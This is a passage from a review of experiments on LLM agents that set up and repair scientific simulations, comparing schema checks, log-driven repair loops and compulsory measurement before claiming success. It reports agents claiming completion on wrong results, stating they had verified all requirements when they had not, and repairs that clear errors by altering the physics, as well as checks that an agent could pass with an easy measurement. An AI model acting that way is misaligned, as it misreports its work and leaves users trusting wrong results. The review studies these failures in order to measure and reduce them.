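Ablations on GEOS, a program that simulates fluid flow and rock deformation underground, give more direct evidence. GEOS has a schema, a formal list of the elements and attributes that its input files may contain. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a check against this schema in two forms, as a tool that a coding agent could call at any time and as a gate that sent the agent back to work if it tried to finish with an invalid file. They scored each input file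 from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference file, and gave missing or unreadable files a 0.

With both forms of the check, the average score on ten harder tasks rose from 0.720 to 0.781, and the standard deviation across three repeats fell from 0.081 to 0.002. The best version of the system, which also had a sheet of notes on GEOS, reached 0.789. All of its gain came from two tasks on which the unaided agent had scored badly. On 17 easier tasks, adding both forms of the check made almost no difference (0.910 against 0.917).

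The check did not reduce wrong values. On the easier tasks, a language model sorted the 51 attempts in each configuration by their main fault. A wrong attribute value was the main fault in 12 attempts by the unaided agent and in 15 by the agent with both forms of the check. Ho and colleagues point out that a more complete file has more values that can be wrong, which may explain the increase. They scored the files rather than simulation results, so the study does not show how many of these wrong values would have changed a result.

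A schema check stops malformed input. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a study of an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms, reports that 18 of 36 malformed requests reached execution after the developers switched the check off.

The GEOS study *Reliability by Architecture* also checks whether the simulation matched the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote inputs for two carbon-storage problems, with ten attempts per problem in each of four configurations. The configurations differed in the help the model received, but the acceptance criteria stayed the same. A run was accepted only if it completed, passed physics checks such as mass conservation, and matched the request.

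| Help given to the model | Valid under the schema | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, plus automatic correction of the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, plus fixed code that computes initial conditions and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Every input in the second and third configurations obeyed the schema, but none set up the requested problem acceptably. The checks withheld all of those runs, which protected the user but left the tasks unsolved. The tasks became solvable when prewritten code did the calculations that the model had been getting wrong. The team developed this code on the same two problems, so the success rate of 20 out of 20 probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

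In another test, the researchers put seven defects into a valid model and bypassed the pre-run checks. Five of the defects stopped the solver or failed a later check. The other two passed. One was a negative density for the solid rock, which a simple limit on the input would have caught. The second gave the caprock, which is supposed to seal in the carbon dioxide, the same permeability as the storage rock below it. Only a comparison with the requested layers reveals that error.

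Operating schedules need the same comparison. During development, a user asked for a simulation that injected 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then stopped. The model wrote inputs that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped. The mass-conservation check still passed because all the gas was accounted for.

*HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) describes an agent for particle-collision simulations that checks settings before the run. Fixed code extracts the collision energy, the number of events and other explicit choices directly from the user's request, and restores them if the language model has changed them. The check therefore does not depend on the model's interpretation of the request, but it covers only quantities that the code can recognise. *GranularGPT* (2026) deals with simulations of sand and other grains. Before the run, fixed code tests whether the time step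 is short enough for the size and stiffness of the grains, and whether the material properties suit the chosen contact model. It repairs a fault only when the repair leaves the intended physics unchanged, and otherwise reports the fault to the user.

Another approach is to run a small piece of the simulation first. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) puts LAMMPS scripts through a parser and then a shortened run. It then checks whether each script that executes meets a list of the conditions the prompt required.

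### Checking the model after every step

Most of these checks apply to a description of the whole simulation. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead has an agent check the model while building it. The agent works in Abaqus, a commercial program that computes how structures deform, and follows a plan divided into steps such as defining the material or applying the loads. Each step has its own contract, which specifies the objective, the modelling operations and how to verify the outcome.

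The agent writes a script for one step and runs it on a temporary copy of the model. If Abaqus reports no error, the agent reads back properties such as the type and number of mesh elements. It also inspects a rendered image of the model, since the direction of a load is easier to judge from a picture than from coordinates. It saves the step to the main model only if all these checks pass. The agent judges its own work in this setup, whereas LatticeMind's gate is fixed code.

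MarkovSim also tries to settle ambiguities before any modelling starts. Lei and colleagues give an example of a language model that received a request for a cube under compression and chose a 10 mm edge, steel and a compression of 0.5 mm without asking. MarkovSim's first agent asks about such gaps, and an engineer must approve the specification and the plan. Giving an agent the chance to ask may not be enough. When Ho and colleagues removed details from their GEOS tasks and gave the agent a tool for consulting a supervisor, it used the tool in about 3% of trials and mostly copied values from example files.

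Lei and colleagues ran six standard engineering problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference value. These passes reflect the combined work of the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the engineer and reviewed the agent's work at 134 points without access to the reference values. Its reviews included 27 requests for corrections, all about engineering intent, such as the direction of a load. One problem, the buckling of an L-shaped bracket, needed three or four corrections in every run.

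The agent caught most faults in the step where they arose. Of its 134 revisions, 117 dealt with a fault in the current step. Eight faults passed their step's check and entered the main model, and the agent later repaired seven of them. In four of the eight, the agent had departed from the plan and then checked too loosely, although the same check worked in other runs of the same problem. Two others were conflicts between steps that were each sound on their own, so no check of a single step could have found them.

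One of those conflicts, a mismatch of units, became apparent only when the agent extracted the results. The attempted repair damaged the model, and the run ended without an answer. In the other failed run, the agent reported a stress of nearly the right size but with the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression, and neither its own checks nor the reviewer detected the error. Lei and colleagues recommend fixed-code checks that span several steps. They did not run MarkovSim without its step-by-step checks, so nobody yet knows how many of the 16 passes depended on those checks.

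## Experiments on reading logs and repairing failed runs

An agent can use the log a solver writes while running to repair its own input files. In JutulGPT and the run-then-repair variant that Vegh and colleagues compared with LatticeMind, the agent runs the solver, searches the log for errors, edits the input files and tries again until a run finishes or it runs out of attempts.

Foam-Agent, which sets up fluid-flow simulations in OpenFOAM, has one of the better documented repair loops. In *Foam-Agent 2.0*, Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) divide the work among agents that plan the files, make the mesh, write the inputs and run the solver. If a run fails, the runner agent matches the log against known error patterns and records each error's message, location and severity. A reviewer agent reads these records with the affected files and proposes the smallest edit that should remove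 the errors without violating the user's conditions. It also sees earlier edits and the errors that followed them, which helps it avoid repeating failed fixes. In the algorithm given in a later version of the paper, the loop ends at the first run that finishes successfully, so the reviewer never examines a finished run.

### What an agent can learn from a log

A crash is the easiest failure to find because most solvers print an error message, often naming the faulty file or setting. A missing completion marker is nearly as easy to find and reveals runs that the computing cluster killed before the solver could print anything. Some audits require this marker before accepting a result. Logs also record residuals, so an agent can see whether the equations were converging.

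Completion and convergence need separate checks. Quantum ESPRESSO, an open-source DFT program, can print "JOB DONE" even when the electron density did not converge. An agent that looks only for that marker will miss the line in the log about the failed convergence. Neither check catches a wrong input value, such as the aluminium stiffness entered for the steel bar.

*MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores another OpenFOAM agent on a scale that separates these stages. A run gets 0 if the mesh fails, 1 if the solver then fails, 2 if it runs without converging and 3 if it reaches the requested end time. It gets 4 or 5 if the commands and scripts that process the output also run. An agent could determine all of this from logs and file listings. For a 6, a language model has to judge the result plausible, and for a 7 a person has to judge it correct. With GPT-4o, the agent reached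 7 in 86.9% of runs on 13 tasks, most of them close to OpenFOAM's own tutorials.

One example in MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 involves an error that didn't appear in the log. The user had asked for the largest y+ in a flow, a dimensionless distance between a wall and the nearest mesh cell. The extraction script read the wrong array, ran normally and returned 0.0. The system has an extra step in which a model reviews the final result, and this reviewer rejected the value as physically impossible. It then accepted the corrected script's result of 19.6. But when rejecting the zero, the reviewer had given the usual targets as 30 to 300, or below 1, and 19.6 is in neither range. It may well be the true value for that mesh, but the review didn't establish that.

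### More finished runs than correct ones

Yue and colleagues tested Foam-Agent's loop by removing the reviewer. They ran the agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 110 OpenFOAM tasks, created by varying the parameters of 11 tutorial cases. Without the reviewer, between 45.4% and 57.3% of the simulations ran, depending on how random the model's output was and whether the agent wrote the files in order of their dependencies. With the reviewer and up to ten rounds of repair, 86.4% to 88.2% ran. The agent needed fewer than two rounds on average, and in the main configuration it used only about 6% more tokens.

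The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Yue and colleagues also ran a version of Foam-Agent without the reviewer as a stand-in for a rival system, and it completed only 37.3% of the same tasks with the same model. They don't explain why this result differs from the ablation. In both comparisons, the reviewer got many more simulations to run, which was their only criterion for success.

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from an overlapping team, adds a test of the answer by comparing the final flow field with a reference simulation. It uses the same 110 tasks, under the name FoamBench Basic. A run fully succeeds only if it finishes and has a normalised squared error of at most 10%. The best configuration, Foam-Agent with its reviewer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished 83.6% of the tasks but fully succeeded on only 33.6%.

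The benchmark also includes runs without the reviewer, so readers can see what happened to the extra runs that the repairs saved. The table converts the published rates into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Finished, without → with reviewer | Accurate, without → with reviewer | Finished but inaccurate, without → with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 → 92 | 22 → 37 | 19 → 55 |
| o3-mini | 48 → 63 | 28 → 29 | 20 → 34 |
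| GPT-4o | 50 → 65 | 28 → 31 | 22 → 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 → 57 | 10 → 21 | 10 → 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 → 20 | 15 → 15 | 6 → 5 |

With the reviewer, 117 more runs finished across the five models, but the number of accurate runs rose by only 30. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reviewer raised measured capability from 20% to 34% of tasks, but it also nearly tripled the number of tasks on which the agent delivered an inaccurate flow field. Of the model's finished runs, 54% were accurate without the reviewer and 40% with it, so users had less reason to trust a result when the reviewer was used.

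Some of these inaccurate results may have been obvious to anyone who looked at them, so the last column is an upper limit on silent errors. But the accuracy test is quite lenient. A normalised squared error of 10% corresponds to a typical error of about 32% of the field's typical size, because the square root of 0.10 is about 0.32. When Somasekharan and colleagues tightened the limit to 1%, the best configuration's success rate fell from 33.6% to 26.4%. The test can also fail correct simulations of unsteady flows. For example, two correct simulations of the swinging wake behind a cylinder will differ at the final moment if they are slightly out of step.

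The same thing happened on 16 harder tasks, which experts had built with new shapes and turbulence models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reviewer raised the number of finished runs from 3 to 10 and accurate runs from 2 to 4.

All of these results come from 2025 and from models that several newer generations have since replaced, so the success rates are out of date as measures of current agents. The loop's failure to detect runs that finish with wrong results may be less outdated, because it doesn't depend on the model. Yue and colleagues leave this problem to future work, suggesting that a model could compare images of the computed flow with the expected physical patterns.

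### Repairing Quantum ESPRESSO inputs

In materials science, *GENIUS* (Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar loop around Quantum ESPRESSO. It looks up relevant settings in a linked map of the program's documentation, drafts an input file and runs it. If the program returns an error, GENIUS retrieves the documentation related to the message and tries again. Each language model has a fixed number of attempts before a presumably stronger one takes over. If the last model fails, the user gets a failure message.

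Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues report that about 80% of 295 requests ended with an input file that ran to completion, and that the system repaired 76% by itself. The 76% is probably the share of initially failed runs. If so, only about one in six first drafts ran. Later attempts also used stronger models, so the recovery did not come only from reading error messages.

In GENIUS, a run counts as successful if it completes, and the validation step tests the input's syntax by running it. The 80% is therefore not a rate of correct results. If a draft for aluminium omits the setting for partly filled electron levels, Quantum ESPRESSO stops with a message about the missing setting, and the loop can add it. But if a draft for iron omits the setting for magnetism, the program uses its default of no magnetism and computes the properties of non-magnetic iron without reporting an error. GENIUS tries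 to prevent such omissions by inferring conditions that the user left unstated, but a completed run doesn't show whether it inferred them correctly.

### Self-debugging in Earth-system analysis

*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, preprint, April 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how repair affects silent errors. The study tested the analysis of finished simulations rather than the simulations themselves. The data came from E3SM, a climate model funded by the US Department of Energy, and covered rivers and land surfaces from 1985 to 1989. The seven tasks ranged from a 3-step summary of river flow at six gauges to a 23-step comparison of the simulated and observed water cycles of six river basins.

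Six models attempted each task four times under two conditions, for 168 runs per condition. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Phi-4. In the first condition, the model received the file paths, variable names and other facts about the data, and wrote a Python script from scratch. In the second, it could only choose from 24 tools that experts had written and checked, set their parameters and connect them into a workflow. A separate engine checked the workflow against the tool catalogue and ran it.

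Zhou and colleagues then gave every crashed run up to three rounds of self-debugging. The model received its original request, the failed script or workflow, and the error message, then wrote a corrected version. Runs that hadn't crashed stayed as they were, because there was no error message to send back.

| Outcome, of 168 runs | Free code, first attempt | Free code, after debugging | Tool library, first attempt | Tool library, after debugging |
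|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent error | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Visibly wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

With free code, debugging got 61 of the 111 crashed runs to finish, but only 6 of them gave correct results. Another 39 produced silent errors, and 16 gave visibly wrong output. The silent-error rate rose from 16% to 39%, and the success rate rose from 5% to 9%. Among the results that looked plausible, the correct share fell from 25% to 19%. With the tool library, the success rate rose from 82% to 85% and the number of silent errors did not change.

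### How a loud error becomes a silent one

Correctly fixing a crash can let a script report a wrong result. Suppose a script mishandles E3SM's calendar, which has no leap years, and also averages over grid cells without weighting them by area. The calendar mistake stops the script before it can produce an average. Once the AI model fixes the dates, the script runs to the end and reports the wrong average.

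A repair can also create a new mistake. If a fluid simulation becomes unstable and crashes, the agent can shorten the time step, which is usually the right remedy. Raising the viscosity tenfold also tends to stabilize the run and let it finish, but the simulation then describes a different fluid. If the agent's only goal is to clear the error message, it has no reason to prefer the first repair unless something forces it to keep the physical values the user specified.

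Zhou and colleagues say that debugging may introduce errors or uncover existing ones, but they don't measure how often it does each. Their totals suggest that uncovered errors could explain much of the increase. Of the 57 free-code runs that did not crash at first, 9 (16%) were correct, compared with 6 of the 61 repaired runs (10%). This difference is small enough that the repairs may not have introduced many errors. The comparison is rough, because the crashes may have been concentrated in harder tasks or weaker models.

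Repairs clearly introduced new errors in three runs with the tool library. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to calculate the water left after subtracting evaporation and runoff from precipitation. While repairing its crashed workflows, it dropped the step that subtracted runoff, and the workflows then finished with visibly wrong output. Zhou and colleagues call self-debugging safe when a model can only combine validated tools, but these runs are an exception, because every tool worked and the repaired workflows were still wrong.

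The causes they assigned to the failures fit the general explanation. Wrong paths, incompatible data types and mismatched array sizes stop a script with an error message, but forgotten unit conversions, missing area weights and unsuitable interpolation methods usually don't. Such mistakes in method caused 24 of the 27 silent errors in the first free-code attempts. After debugging, failures due to a wrong algorithm or a missing step rose from 5 to 34.

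The three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were half of the models tested but produced 26 of the 39 silent errors that came from repaired crashes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that greater capability made the repaired code more convincing but not more correct. A simpler explanation may be that stronger models get more crashed scripts to run, which gives them more chances to produce a silent error.

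### How far the comparison goes

Zhou and colleagues accepted a result as correct only if its numerical files matched a reference bit for bit, so any difference in method counted as a failure. In one of GPT-5's silent errors, the script ignored the fraction of each coastal grid cell that was land, but its basin averages were still within 1 to 2% of the reference, which a hydrologist might accept for some purposes. Other errors were much larger. One script by Claude Opus 4.6 left out a normalisation and reported a distance between two river-flow distributions as 54,144 when the reference was 0.32.

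The standard also favours the tool library. The references came from hand-built workflows, so a model that calls the same tools with the same parameters will reproduce their output exactly, while a script written from scratch could use an equally defensible method and still fail. For example, five of the six models averaged daily river flow into monthly values before finding the extremes, which smooths out the peaks. This may be a shared mistake, but such agreement could also mean that the request was unclear. The gap between 9 and 137 correct first attempts therefore overstates the library's advantage. The measured effect of debugging free code is less affected, because the same standard applied before and after debugging.

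A second limit is that error messages were the only feedback the models received. They could not inspect the data, look at their own figures or test part of a script before submitting it, as many coding agents now can. An agent with those abilities might notice that its rainfall values were a thousand times too low, or it might still stop as soon as the script ran. The study's 39% is therefore not an estimate for every agent that debugs its own code.

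The tool library worked by leaving the model fewer decisions to make. The tools handled unit conversion, area weighting and averaging over time, and no failure in that condition came from a mistake in those operations. The remaining failures came from mistakes in choosing and connecting the tools. All eight silent errors came from o4-mini, which often entered the years as the pair 1985 and 1989 instead of the whole period. The tools accepted the pair, loaded two years of data instead of five and finished normally, so self-debugging was never triggered.

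The three strongest models succeeded in 83 of 84 first attempts with the library, and in all 84 after debugging. However, the tests included only tasks that the library could handle. Zhou and colleagues warn that some models will try to build a workflow from the available tools even when the request needs something else. The tools also need maintenance. If a new version of E3SM changes its variable names or output conventions, a tool that was once correct may keep running but return wrong values.

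## Experiments that require the agent to check its result before reporting it

The repair loops in Foam-Agent, GENIUS and the E3SM study stop once a run finishes, so they don't require the agent to check its result. Developers can encourage or require a check in three ways. They can ask for one in the prompt, though the agent may skip it. They can return the results to the agent and let it try again, leaving it to decide when to stop. Or they can have the scaffold reject any claim of success made without a measurement.

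For the steel bar, a prompt might ask the agent to compare the deflection with the textbook formula. An iterating agent would receive the deflection and could revise the model. Under a compulsory check, the scaffold would block the report until the agent had seen the deflection of its final model. The check must cover the final model because agents sometimes change their code after testing it and submit the new version unchecked. Hamdi and colleagues found this in 15 (6.0%) of the failed finite-element submissions they analysed.

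### Measuring a part before calling it finished

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested a compulsory check in computer-aided design (CAD). An agent reads a description of a mechanical part and writes Python code that builds it as a solid. A fixed program then measures the solid and compares it with the task's requirements. The 13 tasks include a washer, a stepped shaft, a plate with holes widened at the top for bolt heads, and two edits to existing parts. Together they have 122 requirements, most with a tolerance.

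The study counts a silent failure when the code produces a valid solid that fails at least one requirement and the agent explicitly claims completion. Code that produces no valid solid counts as a loud failure, whatever the agent claims.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every task three times, for 156 attempts per condition. In the single-shot condition, the agent sent its code once and could write "DONE" in the same reply. In the measure-then-claim condition, the scaffold ran the code and returned the solid's overall dimensions, volume and centre of mass, along with the radius, position and length of each cylindrical feature. It didn't return the required values or a verdict, so the agent had to compare the measurements with the requirements on its own. If the agent wrote "DONE" beside new code, the scaffold rejected the claim and sent the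 new measurements. After four turns, the agent got one last chance to confirm, and sending more code at that point ended the attempt without a claim.

Silent failures fell from 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) to 5 (3.2%). Agents claimed completion in 80.8% of attempts, down from 98%, and 96.0% of those claims were correct, up from 64.1%. In a third condition, the same model acted as planner, coder and checker in turn. It produced 4 silent failures, but claimed completion in only 57.1% of attempts and solved the task in 61.5%, slightly less often than the single-shot agents.

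### How much of the gain came from abstaining

The published counts can be combined to give the outcome of every attempt in the first two conditions.

| Outcome, of 156 attempts | Single-shot | Measure-then-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 121 |
| Valid but wrong, claimed as finished (silent failure) | 22 | 5 |
| Valid but wrong, not claimed | 0 | 22 |
| No valid solid | 34 | 8 |

The number of valid but wrong parts rose from 22 to 27. On these totals, silent failures fell entirely because agents no longer claimed that wrong parts were finished. The improvement in the parts themselves came from those that previously failed to build. Attempts without a valid solid fell by 26, and correct parts rose by 21.

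These are net changes, so they don't show what happened to each part. Some single-shot silent failures may have become correct parts, while some parts that had failed to build became valid but wrong. When Rodrigues and colleagues matched attempts by task, model and repetition, 25 went from failure to success and 4 from success to failure.

Some of the 22 unclaimed parts may also not reflect a decision to abstain. An agent that was still editing when its turns ran out counts as not having claimed completion. With more turns, some of these parts might have become successes and others silent failures.

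Still, of their final valid parts, the agents withheld 22 of the 27 wrong ones (81%) and none of the 121 correct ones. These counts would miss any false alarm that led an agent to damage a correct part before the end.

### Optional and compulsory measurement

To separate the effect of the rule from that of iteration, Rodrigues and colleagues ran the same loop, with the same measurements, under a looser rule that let an agent end the attempt by writing "DONE" beside unmeasured code. The loop's prompt told agents to claim completion only after reviewing the measurements of their latest code. If the rule was the only change, as the researchers say, the looser version still told agents to check their code but made iteration optional.

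| | Single-shot | Optional measurement | Compulsory measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures, of 156 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Claims that were correct | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% |
| Tasks solved | 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.6% |

When measurement was optional, the agents solved no more tasks than they did in a single reply. Rodrigues and colleagues credit the gain from required measurement to the rule rather than the feedback. That distinction seems wrong to me, because the rule works by making sure the agent gets the feedback.

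 The ablation does show that offering measurements, even with an instruction to use them, achieves much less than requiring them.

The evidence is stronger for the accuracy of claims than for silent failures. The difference between 14 and 5 silent failures is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and Qwen had none under the looser rule but two under the strict one. The looser runs with Sonnet and Qwen also took place three months after the strict ones. Haiku and DeepSeek had no such gap, and together they had 10 silent failures in 78 attempts under the looser rule and 3 under the strict one.

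One ambiguous task inflates the absolute rates of silent failure. It describes an L-shaped bracket whose depth can be read two ways, and it accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three main conditions. With the bracket excluded, silent failures still fall from 16 to 2 of 144 between conditions. Most of the errors were large, such as a missing recess or holes on the wrong circle, and halving every tolerance changed no verdict. A mechanical engineer who didn't know the grader's verdicts disagreed with 3 of the 18 silent failures on the other tasks, but he was one of the paper's authors.

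The study is the nearest controlled test, but it used design software rather than a scientific solver. A CAD request states the part's required dimensions, and measuring the part shows whether it has them. The user of a simulation usually doesn't know the answer in advance. Measuring the model of the steel bar would reveal a section of 25 mm instead of 20 mm, but not a mesh that is too coarse or a load that makes the steel yield. A compulsory check on a simulation would therefore probably detect a smaller share of errors.

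### A verification loop for data preparation

Data preparation, which turns raw files into tables ready for analysis, has a similar problem. Suppose a file lists the companies in a stock index for each date, with all of that date's companies in one cell. An agent that reads only the first company in each cell will produce a normal-looking table that follows one stock instead of the index.

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested a loop called PRVR (Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve) on such tasks at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. A model first lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. The agent then does the task. In the verification stage, a model reads the submitted answer while fixed code checks each file's format, and a format failure forces a rejection. The last stage either sends corrections back to the agent or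 refers the task to a person.

This loop requires verification, but fixed code measures only the format. Chen and Arifuzzaman leave checks on the data itself to future work.

The experiment compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without the loop on 39 task settings, three times each, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the loop as a reference.

| | Haiku alone | Haiku with PRVR | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
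| Hazards that the agent reported | 74% | 90% | 85% |
| Mean score, of 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Tasks passed | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Tokens per task | 0.32 million | 0.37 million | 0.50 million |

The study measures how often the agent warned about hazards in the data, such as missing sources or unconverted units. Unreported hazards fell from 26% to 10%. This differs from the silent-failure rate in the CAD experiment, since an agent can mention a hazard and still get the numbers wrong, or get them right without mentioning it. The scorer also detects warnings by searching for keywords, so it may credit an agent that uses the right words without understanding the problem.

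Verification contributed very little to the total gain of 0.18 in score. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 0.011 to retrying after a failed verification, 0.103 to planning and 0.087 to more tolerant parsing of answers, while losses on some tasks took away 0.019. The original scaffold had rejected otherwise acceptable answers wrapped in an extra layer of formatting, which Haiku alone had produced in 15% of its runs.

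Haiku with the loop had a higher mean score than Sonnet without it, at about a quarter of the list price, but passed fewer tasks outright. The difference in mean scores is statistically borderline (p = 0.035 and 0.058 on two tests). The study didn't run Sonnet with the loop, so it can't show whether the stronger model would have improved too. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that Haiku could notice many hazards but needed a loop that prompted it about them, although two weaker models gained nothing from the same loop.

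### Magnitude and unit assertions

No ablation appears to have isolated the effect of expected-magnitude assertions on the results of a scientific agent. Two studies come close.

*AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) tests a check on physical dimensions. The system looks for dimensionless groups, combinations of quantities whose units cancel, such as the Reynolds number. A language model first assigns dimensions to each quantity in the problem. GPT-5 mini then compares these assignments with reference records and can request one revision. Three models each completed 200 trials across ten physical problems.

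| Model assigning the dimensions | Success before revision | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

The check caught some basic mistakes, such as assigning the dimension of time to a temperature difference. It helped the weakest model most, as expected from the earlier gate arithmetic. It also raised false alarms. On one problem, the models assigned every dimension correctly, but 6 of the 60 trials failed because of faults in the reviewer's corrections or citations.

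The trials had no comparison group that got a second attempt without the check, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. For the two weaker models, some may also come from a stronger reviewer's help. The check applies to the inputs of the analysis, so it does not test whether the final result has a plausible size.

Physicists publish limits on how strongly dark matter can interact with ordinary matter, usually as curves on a graph. Some papers plot the strength of the interaction and others plot its square, so a program that confuses the two can be off by many powers of ten. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, Yuan and Ramanathan (2026) built a fixed pipeline that uses magnitude assertions to check that the values are a plausible size for the quantity the model identified. In one case, the check prevented a conversion that would have shifted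 a nearly correct curve by a factor of a million.

Even a wide band catches gross errors like that one and the 100 kN load on the steel bar. But only three papers triggered this check, and a curve from one of them was still wrong by a factor of about 2,500 for another reason. Across all its automatic checks, the pipeline rejected or downgraded candidate curves in 50 of 329 papers. Yuan and Ramanathan don't report a run without the checks or say how many of those candidates were valid.

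The same study also tested a freer agent that chose how to read each paper and could check its own work, without the pipeline's rules. With Claude Fable 5, 52.6% of the agent's comparable curves met the accuracy and coverage standard, against 20.9% for the pipeline. The two systems differ in too many ways for this gap to be evidence against magnitude checks, but the checks clearly didn't make up for the pipeline's rigid procedure.

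### When a compulsory check becomes a formality

The main objection to compulsory checks is that an agent that chooses what to measure can pass them with an easy measurement. A check can also be designed to test too little. The one in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) requires that a run has finished and that the promised files exist, but it checks numerical results only if the acceptance criteria list them.

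*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) proves that an agent can never end in false success if only the scaffold can declare success, no check passes when its condition is false, and the conditions together imply the goal. An agent that writes its own conditions may not satisfy the last assumption. For the steel bar, it might check only that the clamp forces balance.

There is some evidence that checking a report against the agent's own results does little to show whether those results are correct. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended scientific analysis, evaluators checked whether the claims in each analysis agreed with its results. The claims agreed in 91.8% of cases with correct results and 91.0% of cases with wrong ones, so passing the check barely changes the odds that a result is wrong (it multiplies them by 0.99). An agent that made only this check on its own report would learn equally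 little.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports the same weakness in agents' own final checks. In every failed run it reviewed, an agent working on command-line tasks ended by reporting that it had verified all the requirements. In three cases the agent had seen a discrepancy but blamed it on something outside its work, such as a defect in its own test.

The CAD results look very different. Among the final valid parts, the odds of an error were about 0.19 times as high when the agent claimed completion as when it did not. In that study, however, the scaffold chose the measurements and took them from the final part, so the agent only had to compare them with the request. Even this comparison could be a formality. DeepSeek built a bushing whose bore stopped halfway through, noted in its last reply that the bore was half the required length, and still wrote "DONE".

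The objection applies more to PRVR, because its verification stage relied mostly on a model reading the answer, and the retries that stage triggered barely raised the score.

Other designs take the choice of evidence away from the agent. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker for computer-use agents can inspect only the original task and the machine, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), agents copied or deleted files in a storage service spread over several sites. An operator wrote the condition for success before the agent started, and a separate program checked whether the files had arrived or gone. Without this check, 23 of 56 copying tasks on a healthy service had not met the condition by the deadline. With the check, which could wait or send the agent back, all 106 copying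 and deletion tasks on the healthy service eventually finished, and no later observation contradicted an accepted report.

A file's size at its destination is much easier to specify than the correctness of a simulation, though. The studies also differ in their tasks and models, not only in who chose the check. A direct test of the objection would be to repeat the CAD experiment, requiring the agents to take a measurement but letting them choose which one.

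## Tests of checks against known errors and independent models

An ablation measures the combined effect of a check and the agent's response to it. If removing the check leaves the success rate unchanged, the check may never have flagged anything, the agent may have failed to repair the flagged results, or false alarms may have offset the repairs. A simpler test leaves out the agent. Researchers run the check on results known to be right or wrong and count the flags in each group. This gives the detection and false-alarm rates, but doesn't show whether an agent would repair a flagged result.

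The wrong results can be agents' own failures or defects that researchers seed into correct work. Agents' failures are realistic, but a collection of them may repeat the same few mistakes. Seeded defects can cover more kinds of mistake, including some that agents rarely make. *Reliability by Architecture* also tests repair, by starting two runs from identical copies of a defective GEOS input, one with repair on and one with it off. Local repairs corrected three seeded defects without damaging the valid parts of the input, but three cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

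The counts also depend on knowing which results are wrong. In *More with Less* (2026), a study of agents that translate scientific code, the routine check compiled each translated program, ran it and checked its output. A stricter verifier then examined 999 programs and rejected 117 that the routine check had passed, including 31 with placeholder code instead of a real implementation. But the stricter verifier was a language model, so some of the 117 may have been correct, and it may have missed other errors.

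### Thirty silent errors in factory models

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had a firmer standard for their factory models, which are discrete-event simulations. The program jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing its work. The agents built the models in SimuLean, an open simulator that the two researchers designed for agents to operate with commands like adding a machine or connecting it to a queue. The 18 tasks ranged from a single machine to published production lines.

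For each task, the researchers wrote a reference model before the main experiment. A separate program ran the agent's final model 100 times and compared it with the reference. To count as valid, a model had to match the reference within 5% on throughput and utilisation (the share of time that a machine or worker is busy) and within 15% on queue contents and waiting times.

The earlier figure of 93 valid models in 108 attempts is for Claude Opus 5.5 alone. The full experiment also included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two ablations, for a total of 243 attempts. Of these, 207 produced valid models, 30 ended in silent errors and 6 hit the token limit without producing a model.

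SimuLean has a build-and-run gate, which builds the model and requires a short run to finish without an error, a stall or a deadlock. The gate blocked none of the 216 attempts made with it switched on, so it cannot have caused the small difference found in the ablation. Agents there built 24 valid models in 27 attempts with the gate and 23 in 27 without it.

The researchers then wrote eight behavioural checks that need only the agent's model, without a reference. The table gives the 30 silent errors by type and the number these checks flagged.

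| Mistake | Silent errors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as working during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Demand doubled again in a model that already included the increase | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | 1 |
| Priority rule added that the request did not contain | 2 | 0 |
| Forklift handling that differed from the request | 1 | 0 |

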